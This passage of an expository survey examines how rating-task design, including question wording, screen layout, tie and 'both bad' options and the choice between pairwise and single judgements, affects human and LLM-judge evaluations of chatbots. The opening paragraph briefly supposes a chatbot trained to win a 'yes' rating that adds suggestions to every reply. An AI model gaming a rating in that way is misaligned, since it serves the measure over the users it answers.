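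Raters should agree almost perfectly on the second question, and a no shows the developer exactly what was missing. But the question no longer covers comfort, so response A fails even if it was what the user needed. It also doesn't cover the quality of the advice, and a chatbot trained to get a yes might add a suggestion to every reply. Covering everything that "helpful" might mean would take several such questions, and each one would take raters more time.

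Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same items differently depending on whether they answer a factual question or judge if a rule was broken. Models trained on the factual labels made notable errors when predicting the judgements. The study wasn't about rating chatbots, but a developer who asks raters whether a response "suggested something to do" and uses the answer as a substitute for "helpful" takes a similar risk.

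Another remedy is to keep the general term and define it in detail. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested this on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and every group gave yes-or-no labels to the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None beyond the question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
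| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria instead of personal feelings had almost no effect on agreement by itself, but the guidelines raised it greatly. Chance agreement doesn't explain the increase, since the rate inferred from the kappas was similar in all three groups (67% to 71%). This supports the view that ABC-Eval's detailed instructions and training contributed to its high agreement. But raters who follow guidelines are reporting what whoever wrote the guidelines considers hateful. That suits a company that wants to enforce its own policy, but not a preferred-behaviour question, which is meant to measure what the rater wants.

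### Which is better, or which would you want?

Developers use both wordings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences for training chatbots, annotators chose among statements such as "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions avoided suggesting that a more personalised answer was better. The first wording encourages raters to apply a general standard, while the second encourages them to consider what they want themselves. These can favour different responses, as in the birthday example. Comparing the two datasets can't show how much the wording matters, because they also differ in their raters, tasks and answer options.

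In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed only the question, though their participants judged a vehicle's paths in a simple game rather than chatbot responses. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. After learning these rules, participants compared pairs of short paths. One group chose the path they preferred, another the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third the path that "reflects better decision-making". The last two can differ because a poor decision can have a good outcome, as when someone unwisely buys a lottery ticket and wins.

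The question about outcomes moved participants' choices towards the path with more points by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been chance. Each group had only nine people. In a second game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, ten people answered each question, and neither new wording had a significant effect of the intended kind. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted choices towards good decision-making.

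Teaching people to apply a particular rule to the same game had a much larger effect than changing the question, which fits the hate speech results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the distinction between outcomes and decisions mostly disappears when people judge a single response, as they do in most chatbot training. It could matter more when they judge whole conversations.

### Questions that suggest an answer

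A question can also reveal which answer the researcher hopes for. In *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) compare "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" with a neutral question about how the two sentences compare in fluency. The first implies that A is more fluent. Instructions can have a similar effect, for example if all the sample answers resemble the output of the researcher's own system.

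These examples are hypothetical, and Schoch and colleagues didn't measure how much such wording changes ratings. They describe a 2012 experiment in which participants tended to say they preferred whichever interactive computer system they believed the interviewer had developed, even when it was worse. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a related effect, in which the way researchers presented a language model influenced users' ratings of it. The effect was larger in the most open-ended of three tasks, but this may be only because it grew over the session. Both experiments changed what people believed about a system rather than the wording of a question.

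Readers often can't check whether a study asked leading questions, because the paper doesn't give the wording. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human raters, only eight reported the exact questions.

### One screen or several

The layout of the questions can change the answers even when the definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five layouts assigned at random. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

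| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters applied both labels least often when the labels appeared on the same screen. That layout also let them tick any labels that applied, while the others asked about each label separately. A rater who skims a list of boxes can easily leave one blank without deciding that the label doesn't apply. The same could happen with a long checklist of chatbot behaviours.

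People also applied either label less often when it came second, after they had gone through all the tweets for the other one. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round of labelling.

These effects vary in direction, so researchers can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, raters marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both labels were on one screen, and 33.8% or 35.4% when the labels were on separate screens. That is the opposite of the later result. With chatbot replies, Lowe and colleagues found that asking for the overall score on its own page, before the other questions, raised agreement slightly.

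In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The share of tweets that received a label varied more between versions than it had when people did the labelling, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points compared with about 3. But the models' versions included changes that the human experiment didn't, such as presenting six tweets at once, which alone lowered the share labelled as offensive language by 5.9 points.

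Rewording an instruction can also strongly affect a model's answers when the meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

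## How the number of answers and responses on offer changes the result

Researchers who design a rating task decide separately how many answers a rater can choose from and how many responses the rater sees at once. A rater who sees four responses has four possible answers when picking the best one and 24 when ranking them all.

### More answers, less agreement

Giving raters another answer to choose from lowers raw agreement even if they judge just as well as before, because they match less often by chance. The table assumes that raters use every answer equally often. Its last column gives the raw agreement that corresponds to a kappa of 0.5.

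| Answers on offer | Agreement by luck | Raw agreement at a kappa of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% | 75% |
| A, B or tie | 33% | 67% |
| A, B, both good or both bad | 25% | 63% |
| A or B much better, A or B slightly better, or about the same | 20% | 60% |

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the image study mentioned earlier, shows how large this effect can be. Panels of five experts compared Chinese paintings in pairs, with three possible answers, and rated them singly, with five. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs but only 5.7% of single paintings. When the researchers converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses on the same pairs, unanimous agreement rose to 28.7%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap.

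A tie option also makes comparisons depend on thresholds again, since each rater must decide how small a difference counts as a tie. The experts chose ties for between 0% and 25.7% of their answers, and those who chose more ties agreed less with the group. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But experts who had trouble telling paintings apart may also have chosen more ties, and a tie can't match the answer of a colleague who always picks one of the two paintings.

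### How ties change a win rate

In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain the extra parameter, η, as the smallest difference a judge can distinguish. If the rater's impressions of the two responses differ by less than η, the rater calls a tie:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B − η))

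P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_B − q_A − η))

The remaining probability goes to ties. Setting η to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model again. In the table below, A's quality stays 1 higher than B's while η changes. The last column shows how often two independent raters with the same η would give the same answer.

| η | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's win rate, ties dropped | A's win rate, ties as half a win | Two raters agree |
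|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20% | 18% | 77% | 72% | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 81% | 69% | 41% |

Dropping ties makes A look stronger, because ties replace a larger share of B's wins than of A's. Counting each tie as half a win for each side makes A look weaker. In a different model, which Davidson published in 1970, ties replace the same share of each side's wins, so dropping them leaves A's win rate at 73% however many ties there are. Whether dropping ties is safe therefore depends on how raters use them.

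The choice can even reverse a ranking. Suppose raters compare systems X and Y with the same opponent, 100 times each.

| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 60 | 10 | 75% | 60% |
| Y | 60 | 10 | 30 | 67% | 65% |

X rarely loses and Y often wins. Both ways of counting are valid, but a paper that reports only one win rate should also give the number of ties.

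Collecting ties doesn't help show which of two systems is ahead. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) dropped ties in its main analysis, then tried counting them as half a win for each side and counting them all against one model. Neither alternative made small leads easier to detect. Ties do less damage to a ranking of several systems. In a simulation in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), a ranking of five models based on comparisons still had a correlation of 0.8 with their average scores when half the outcomes were ties. This result depended on how close the models were and on the number of comparisons.

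### What a draw means on a public voting site

Much of the evidence on draws comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a message to two anonymous chatbots and vote on the responses. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbot ratings should treat draws this way, using about 160,000 votes, of which 30–40% were draws.

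The researchers went through the votes in order, predicted each outcome from the models' current ratings, and then updated the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved predictions by about 1–3% in relative terms. With the Bradley–Terry method on votes about search tools, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

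Draws seemed to depend more on the user's message than on the models. GPT-4.1 graded 3,000 messages for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely for the easiest messages and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Draws were only 4–11% less likely than average in the tenth of votes where the models' ratings differed most. Rao and Kupper's model predicts a steeper fall as the gap in quality between two responses grows. With η at 1, draws drop from 46% for equal responses to 22% for responses 2 apart. But a model's rating is an average over many messages, so two models with very different ratings can still give equally good answers to an easy question.

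*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a much closer link between draws and evenly matched models. Its median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena and 21.1% across pairs with nearly equal numbers of wins. The two studies measured closeness differently, one by overall ratings and the other by votes between the two models being compared. They may also have counted draws differently, since the site has separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% of Arena votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Counting both as draws gives a rate of 35.7%, which is within Tang and colleagues' range and much higher than the rate for ties alone.

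Ameli and colleagues found that a single value of η for all pairs of models fits the site's votes poorly, with errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting η vary by pair reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Some pairs evidently tie more or less often than the models' strengths alone would suggest.

### Both good or both bad

A plain tie doesn't show whether the rater would have been happy with either response. Offering "both good" and "both bad" restores some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* treats a "both are bad" vote as a sign that neither answer reached the voter's threshold, which makes it equivalent to answering "no" in two yes-or-no judgements. The paper reports a rise in such votes. After accounting for changes in messages, models and the site's interface, it attributes the rest of the rise to voters'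 rising standards. That inference depends on the paper not having missed another cause, but if it is right, a model's share of "both bad" votes may rise without the model getting worse.

Scoring can discard the difference between a tie and "both bad". *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes code that counts each as half a win. One participant suggests treating "both bad" as a loss by both models to an imaginary human expert, which would give the ranking a fixed reference point.

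In *CausalScore* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024), sixteen students compared pairs of responses to the same conversation and chose between "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" and "both are bad". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67. The better response got one point, "both are good" gave each response a point, and "both are bad" gave neither a point. The responses would have received the same points if the students had given a separate yes-or-no answer for each one.

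In one of their examples, a caller asks about the rent for a flat, and three students compare four replies for relevance in all six possible pairs, making 18 judgements. If every judgement had produced a winner, the replies would have received 18 points in total. They received 26, so at least eight judgements must have been "both good". An ordinary win rate would have recorded those as ties, without showing that the students were satisfied with both replies.

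A student who thinks both replies are good but A is slightly better must choose either "A is better", which gives B no points, or "both good", which hides the preference for A. *HelpSteer3-Preference* avoids this problem by reserving the option "neither response is valid" for serious failures. If both responses are acceptable, annotators must choose a winner, even if it is only slightly better.

Raters often pick a winner between two bad responses when they have no separate option for saying that both are bad. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people in India compare chatbot responses in ten languages, with a single tie option for equally good and equally bad responses. Human raters chose a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had separately marked both responses as containing invented information.

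Researchers can also create ties when they combine votes. Watts and colleagues collected three votes per pair and recorded a tie if all three differed, even though two of the raters had then preferred opposite responses. A tie in the final data can therefore mean that raters saw no difference or that they disagreed about which response was better.

### How much better?

Asking how much better a response is lets raters report a small difference without calling it a tie. Belz and Kow tested whether people can do this consistently in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010). Raters saw two computer-generated or human-written texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. Other raters scored the same texts one at a time. Agreement here means Kendall's W, a measure from 0 to 1 of how similarly the raters ranked the systems.

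| Texts | Quality | Pairs of systems separated, ratings | Pairs of systems separated, preferences | Agreement, ratings | Agreement, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | Clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia introductions | Fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weather forecasts | Readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
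| Descriptions of pictures | Clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Descriptions of pictures | Fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Preferences did better on clarity in all three experiments, but the results for fluency and readability were mixed. Preferences separated more systems partly because they provided more data. Raters made 2.5 times as many preference judgements as ratings for the forecasts, and 3.5 times as many for the pictures. Only the Wikipedia experiment had equal numbers of each, and there preferences separated more pairs on clarity but fewer on fluency.

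Differences between raters mostly vanished in the preference versions. Belz and Kow take this as evidence that people express the strength of a preference consistently, but a rater who tends to score generously can't favour both texts on a slider, so some of the improvement was guaranteed. The experiments support comparing texts over rating them, at least for judging clarity. But they had no group that simply chose the better text, so they don't show how much recording the strength of preference added.

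In *SAM Audio* (2025), a study of software that isolates sounds in recordings, listeners scored two outputs side by side and then answered a tie-breaking question about which they preferred. Agreement was higher than with scores alone or preferences alone. Each pair took about two minutes, against one minute for a preference alone, so the same budget paid for half as many pairs.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

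Strength of preference is more useful if strong preferences are also more stable. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response in 68% of cases. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%). With so few comparisons, a gap at least this large would appear about 17% of the time even if strong and slight preferences were equally stable. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

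Suppose that each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, a person's two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 68% implies that p is 80%. A perfect predictor of those preferences would then get only 80% of individual answers right. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so some of the changed answers may reflect hesitation between "slightly better" and "about the same".

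Other studies report higher repeat rates, but their tests were easier. The experts who compared paintings repeated between 78.3% and 93.3% of their answers, but as few as ten other pairs separated the two showings, so they may have remembered some of their answers. Watts and colleagues showed 10% of pairs again with the responses swapped, and the verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time. Those verdicts probably combined three votes, which would make them steadier than one person's. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time.

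Different repeat tests also detect different problems. When a rater answers an identical question differently the second time, Ghafouri and colleagues take it as a sign that the rater may have no real opinion. When the answer changes after the two responses swap places, they suspect that the rater was careless or failed to carry out the task. If a test repeats the question after three days and also swaps the responses, a changed answer doesn't show which of these problems caused it.

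### "Unsure" and "not applicable"

The answers on offer also affect the results of yes-or-no questions about single responses. Suppose a question asks whether the advice in a response was practical, and only 40 of 100 responses contain advice, 30 of it practical. If raters must answer yes or no, the yes rate is 30%. If they can answer "not applicable", the yes rate is 75% among the 40 responses that contain advice. The first figure depends on both how often a chatbot gives advice and how practical that advice is, so the choice of figure could easily change which of two chatbots ranks higher.

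Offering "unsure" as an answer can raise agreement between raters without improving their judgements. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 responses, including only 10 of the 20 hardest. If both mark those 20 as unsure and the researcher drops them, agreement rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). If the researcher keeps "unsure" as a third answer and the raters use it for different responses, agreement falls.

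Lu and colleagues let annotators tick every acceptable reply and gave them a separate "uncertain" option. Without that option, an annotator who couldn't decide would have looked the same as one who rejected every reply. The researchers left out five situations that at least one annotator had marked as uncertain, too few to have much effect on the agreement figures. The "partly true" option that some of the Fraunhofer raters wanted differs from "uncertain" because it expresses a middle position rather than a lack of knowledge.

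### Showing more than two responses

Raters can also judge a larger set of responses at once by choosing the best, choosing the best and the worst, or ranking them all. Each judgement implies several pairwise preferences. If a rater shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, A beats the other three and B and C both beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

| Task | Implied comparisons among K responses | K = 4 | K = 5 |
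|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best | K − 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Choose the best and the worst | 2K − 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Rank them all | K(K − 1)/2 | 6 | 10 |

Ranking several responses at once can save a lot of work. In Feng and colleagues' study, students compared all six pairs of four responses to each of 300 conversations. With three students per pair and five questions, that makes 27,000 answers. Full rankings would have needed 4,500, although each would have taken longer. A rater who sees all four responses together also needs to read each one only once, while six separate pairs require 12 readings.

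But the implied comparisons are not independent. A rater who misreads A and wrongly ranks it first may get three comparisons wrong. Suppose 100 people each rank four equally good responses, one from each of four systems. Each system then takes part in 300 implied comparisons, but its win rate is only as precise as it would be with 180 independent comparisons. Researchers who treat all 300 as separate votes will underestimate their margin of error and find differences that aren't there. They can avoid this by treating each ranking as a single unit when they calculate significance.

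A ranking also hides inconsistency. Someone who compares pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which suggests carelessness or a close call. Ranking all three together makes such a cycle impossible, even if the person is careless. In the painting study, the share of sets of three that formed a cycle ranged from 0.10% to 4.47% across experts.

Choosing the best of several responses is harder than choosing between two. In the earlier example with d′ = 1, a rater picks the better of two responses 76% of the time. With one good response and three equally bad ones, the same rater finds the good one only 55% of the time, because any of the three can seem better than it is. Two raters would agree on 37% of these choices, against 64% for pairs. The answer carries more information (0.30 bits against 0.21), but the rater has to read twice as many responses.

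Scores on best-of-four tests therefore can't be compared directly with scores on pairs. A model that guesses at random which response people chose will be right 25% of the time with four responses and 50% of the time with two. Under the same assumptions, a score of 45% on a best-of-four test shows about as much ability as 68% on pairs.

Yes-or-no answers are a poor way to find the best of four responses. If a rater has an 80% chance of saying yes to each response independently, exactly one of the four gets a yes only 2.6% of the time. A finer scale doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model graded responses using about 20 different scores, and at least two of the four responses shared the top score in 99% of cases.

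Ranking large sets of responses and judging many separate pairs both tire raters. A person who ranks long responses must keep several in mind and may pay less attention to the middle ones. With separate pairs, the number of judgements grows quickly as responses are added. Watts and colleagues tested 20 models in Hindi, which form 190 pairs for every message, and concluded that comparing every pair for hundreds of messages would be unmanageable. The painting experts needed about 108 hours for comparisons and 7 for ratings, even though they compared only half of the possible pairs.

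### When a third response changes the choice between two

Turning a choice among several responses into pairwise preferences relies on Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choose A three times for every two times they choose B, then adding C should take three votes from A for every two it takes from B.

Adding a third response, C, can change whether A or B comes first if C closely resembles one of them. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and C is almost a copy of A. If people pick only their favourite of the three, A and C might get 30% each, while B still gets 40% and comes first. A developer who tests two similar versions of a chatbot against one rival could conclude that the rival is best, even though each version would beat it in a direct comparison. Full rankings avoid this problem, because 60% of people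 would still put A above B.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where the axiom fails in Chatbot Arena, using 1.8 million votes and measures of how similar the models' answers are. Voters there see only two responses, so the data can be used to test whether the odds from different pairs are consistent, but not what happens when voters see a third response.

Neighbouring responses can affect absolute judgements too. In the SAM Audio study, listeners gave an output lower scores when they heard it beside a better one. Raters may therefore answer a yes-or-no question about a chatbot response differently when they see another response beside it.

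### Choosing pairs that are unlikely to tie

If two systems give nearly the same response, a comparison will probably end in a tie and waste the rater's time. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to show raters the most useful pairs first. For each message, they took the probabilities that each model had assigned to the words of its own response and calculated how much the two sets differed. They then sorted the messages from the largest difference to the smallest. The calculation needs no human judgement, but it reflects the models' confidence more than the meaning of their responses.

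In comparisons between two sizes of the model Flan-T5, the top fifth of the list had about 54% fewer ties than a random selection. Between two sizes of Dolly, the better of two measures reduced ties by 22%. The method helped less with models from different families, which already tied less often. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, one measure reduced ties by about 10% and the other slightly increased them.

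Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers defined a tie. They averaged up to ten people's votes and called a result a tie if the two sides were close enough, with a wider margin for models from the same family. That created more ties for the method to remove.

Boubdir and colleagues also report that the top 20–30% of the list was enough to reproduce the ranking from the full set. But the two Dolly models were less than six points apart on the chess-style Elo scale, which gives the higher-rated one an expected win rate of only 50.8%, so their order in the full set could itself have been due to chance.

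The bigger risk is that selected pairs misrepresent ordinary use. Suppose X beats Y by 14 to 6 on the 20 messages where their responses differ most, while the other 80 messages produce 10 wins each and 60 ties. X's win rate is 70% on the selected messages. Across all 100 messages, it is 60% if ties are dropped and 54% if each tie counts as half a win. Selecting pairs this way identifies the better system with fewer judgements but exaggerates how often users would notice the difference. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method under-represents messages on which the models behave alike, and recommend using it to decide which messages to label first, not which to leave out.

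How pairs are selected can also affect measures of consistency. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model screened 100 pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. Even so, 18% of the answers were ties. People would probably have repeated their choices less often on ordinary pairs, where the differences are smaller.

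## What happens when a language model is the rater

Researchers can compare the two formats more cleanly with an LLM judge than with people. They can show the same judge the same responses singly and in pairs, in both orders and many times, and each request starts afresh, whereas a person would recognise the responses or get tired. Researchers still need to check that repeated requests produce new judgements. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that a server had returned exact copies of the judges' earlier answers for 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

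These experiments show how the formats behave when a model answers, not what people want. The judges give their own answers, unlike the models in AttuneBench, which predicted a person's. When Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of news articles from ten to 50, the reliability of scores for summaries rose from 0.711 to 0.959 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correlation with experts' ranking of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

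Most of these studies compare pairwise preferences with scores on a scale. Fewer involve yes-or-no judgements, and findings about a ten-point scale may not apply to them.

### Correct or incorrect, or which is more likely correct?

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, came closest to testing yes-or-no judgements against comparisons. They ranked between 10 and 27 language models on each of five sets of questions with known answers, including school mathematics and obscure facts. Judges who didn't have the answer key marked individual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The same judges saw pairs of answers and chose the one they were more confident was correct.

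The table shows how well each format reproduced the models' true order of accuracy, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse).

| Judge | Comparison, average | Single verdicts, average | Comparison, worst set | Single verdicts, worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
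| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Comparing answers in pairs gave a better ranking than marking single answers in 15 of the 25 combinations of judge and question set. Phi-4 accounts for that whole lead, since the other four judges split 10 to 10. Comparison mainly helped when the judge was very bad at marking single answers.

The test also gave comparison some advantages. The researchers collected roughly two to five times as many comparisons as single verdicts. On the factual questions, they removed pairs in which a model had declined to answer, but they kept these non-answers in the single verdicts. Phi-4 marked 76.7% of the non-answers as incorrect, which lowered models that declined more often in its ranking.

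Comparison was still useful when the judge could answer few of the questions correctly itself. On the factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% correctly. Its comparisons put about 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% for its single verdicts.

Gemma showed the opposite pattern on the same questions, with a tau of 0.67 for single verdicts and 0.24 for comparisons. It marked 91.3% of attempted answers as correct, although even the best model was right only 53.8% of the time. Still, it marked 7.6–21.6% of answers from the three weakest models as incorrect, compared with 1.2–2.2% from the three strongest. Its yes rates were far too high to use as estimates of accuracy, but they ranked the models fairly well because a lenient threshold doesn't necessarily change their order.

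### When scores on a scale tie

Scores on a scale often don't show differences that a judge can see. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell if a response properly uses what the user said earlier. In one example, a user insists on studying online but later accepts a mix of online and classroom teaching. One response takes the change into account, while the other still recommends only online courses. Five judges scored each response in 403 such pairs from 1 to 5 and also compared the two responses directly.

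Direct comparison identified the better response in 89.0% of pairs, while the better response got the higher score in 63.0%. The scores tied in 35.9% of pairs, so the worse response scored higher in only about 1%. Breaking every tie at random would raise the scores' accuracy to 81% and reduce the gap from 26 percentage points to 8.

Neither format showed what was wrong with the worse response. To identify the fault, Liu and colleagues had the judges label single responses as right, as using the user's history too little, or as using it too much. The judges labelled 26.6% of the "too little" responses "too much". These faults need opposite corrections, so a developer who only knew which response won could easily make the wrong change.

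The labels also show how much thresholds matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 62.5% of the errors and Qwen3-32B 32.0%, but DeepSeek also wrongly faulted 10.9% of the good responses, compared with 2.5% for Qwen. Both pairs of rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, so the two judges may have been about equally good at telling good responses from flawed ones. The comparison is approximate because a judge usually had to name the right kind of error to get credit for recognising it.

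*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a similar loss of information with scores from 0 to 100. Across 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score 59.8% of the time, but declared a tie 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly. Choosing by comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while choosing by score achieved 21.1%. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time.

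That advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge had to find the best of four responses and the researcher counted the cost of each method. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring for both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Four responses require six comparisons, and the extra reading uses up budget that could otherwise pay for repeated scores.

### Winners in very close pairs

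Breaking a tie helps only if one response is really better. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of good responses that were close in quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times. The average gap between the two scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the judges often chose a winner anyway. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

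This average combines very stable pairs with very unstable ones. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and the judges gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 and 10 of the 29 pairs. So on most pairs they were responding consistently to something, whether quality, style or position. Small score gaps don't prove that the responses were equally good, because the scores averaged above 9 out of 10 and had little room to differ.

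A single comparison is therefore weak evidence about a close pair. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 repeats was enough, on average, to match the verdict from all 50 repeats 95% of the time. Repeating the question reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a bias that affects every repeat.

### How reliable one judge can be

A judge may consistently favour certain systems more than other judges do. Asking more questions doesn't remove this effect, because the judge brings the same taste to every question. Anand calculated the highest reliability that a single judge can reach, however many questions it answers:

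ceiling = V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

V_s is the variance in scores from differences between systems that the judges agree on. V_sj is the variance from individual judges favouring particular systems. A ceiling of 1 means every judge would give the same ranking if it answered enough questions.

| Format | Judges | Ceiling for one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 5 | Six current models | 0.80–0.93, depending on the questions |
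| Scores from 0 to 5 | The same six, a weak model, an old model and a duplicate | 0.60–0.79 |
| Comparison with a fixed opponent, in both orders | Four models | 0.986 |

Comparison did better, but its lead over scoring by current judges is uncertain. Its result of 0.986 comes from only 11 systems, some of them old models that are easy to tell apart from newer ones. Without the 2023 models, the estimates were 0.954 and 0.974, depending on the order of presentation, and the reported 95% interval extended down to 0.824. Scoring by current judges gave results above 0.824 on three of the four sets of questions.

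Better scoring instructions also narrowed the gap. Using the benchmark's original instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and some reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on one set of questions. Some of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison may therefore come from testing it against a poor scale.

Human raters had stronger individual tastes than LLM judges. In scores for news summaries, the ratio of V_sj to V_s was 0.07–0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowdworkers. By the formula, the ceilings are about 0.88–0.93 for LLM judges, 0.75 for experts and 0.60 for crowdworkers.

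### The advantage of being shown first

In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first rather than second. This effect was larger than the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates, which was 7.0 points.

How much the order effect distorts a study depends on the study's design. If a system's true win rate is its average across the two orders, always showing it first overstates that rate by about 4.3 points. When two systems are compared through a common opponent, always showing one before the opponent and the other after it distorts the gap between them by the full 8.6 points. If both systems always appear first, most of the bias cancels out, but some remains because the effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one.

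Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the average advantage a response gets from its position, but doubles the number of requests. In Anand's audit, only about 16% of the papers with judged comparisons reported controlling the order.

Small leads are hard to detect even when the order is balanced. With one judge and 500 questions, two systems' win rates had to differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable from noise. About 70% of the 53 published improvements were smaller than the threshold that applied to them.

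### Confident, complicated or flattering responses

A model comparing two responses can also give too much weight to features irrelevant to the question. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used requests with three formatting rules that a computer program could check. They rewrote responses that followed all three rules to be more assertive, more complicated or more flattering, without breaking any rule. They then asked four judges to assess only whether the responses followed the rules.

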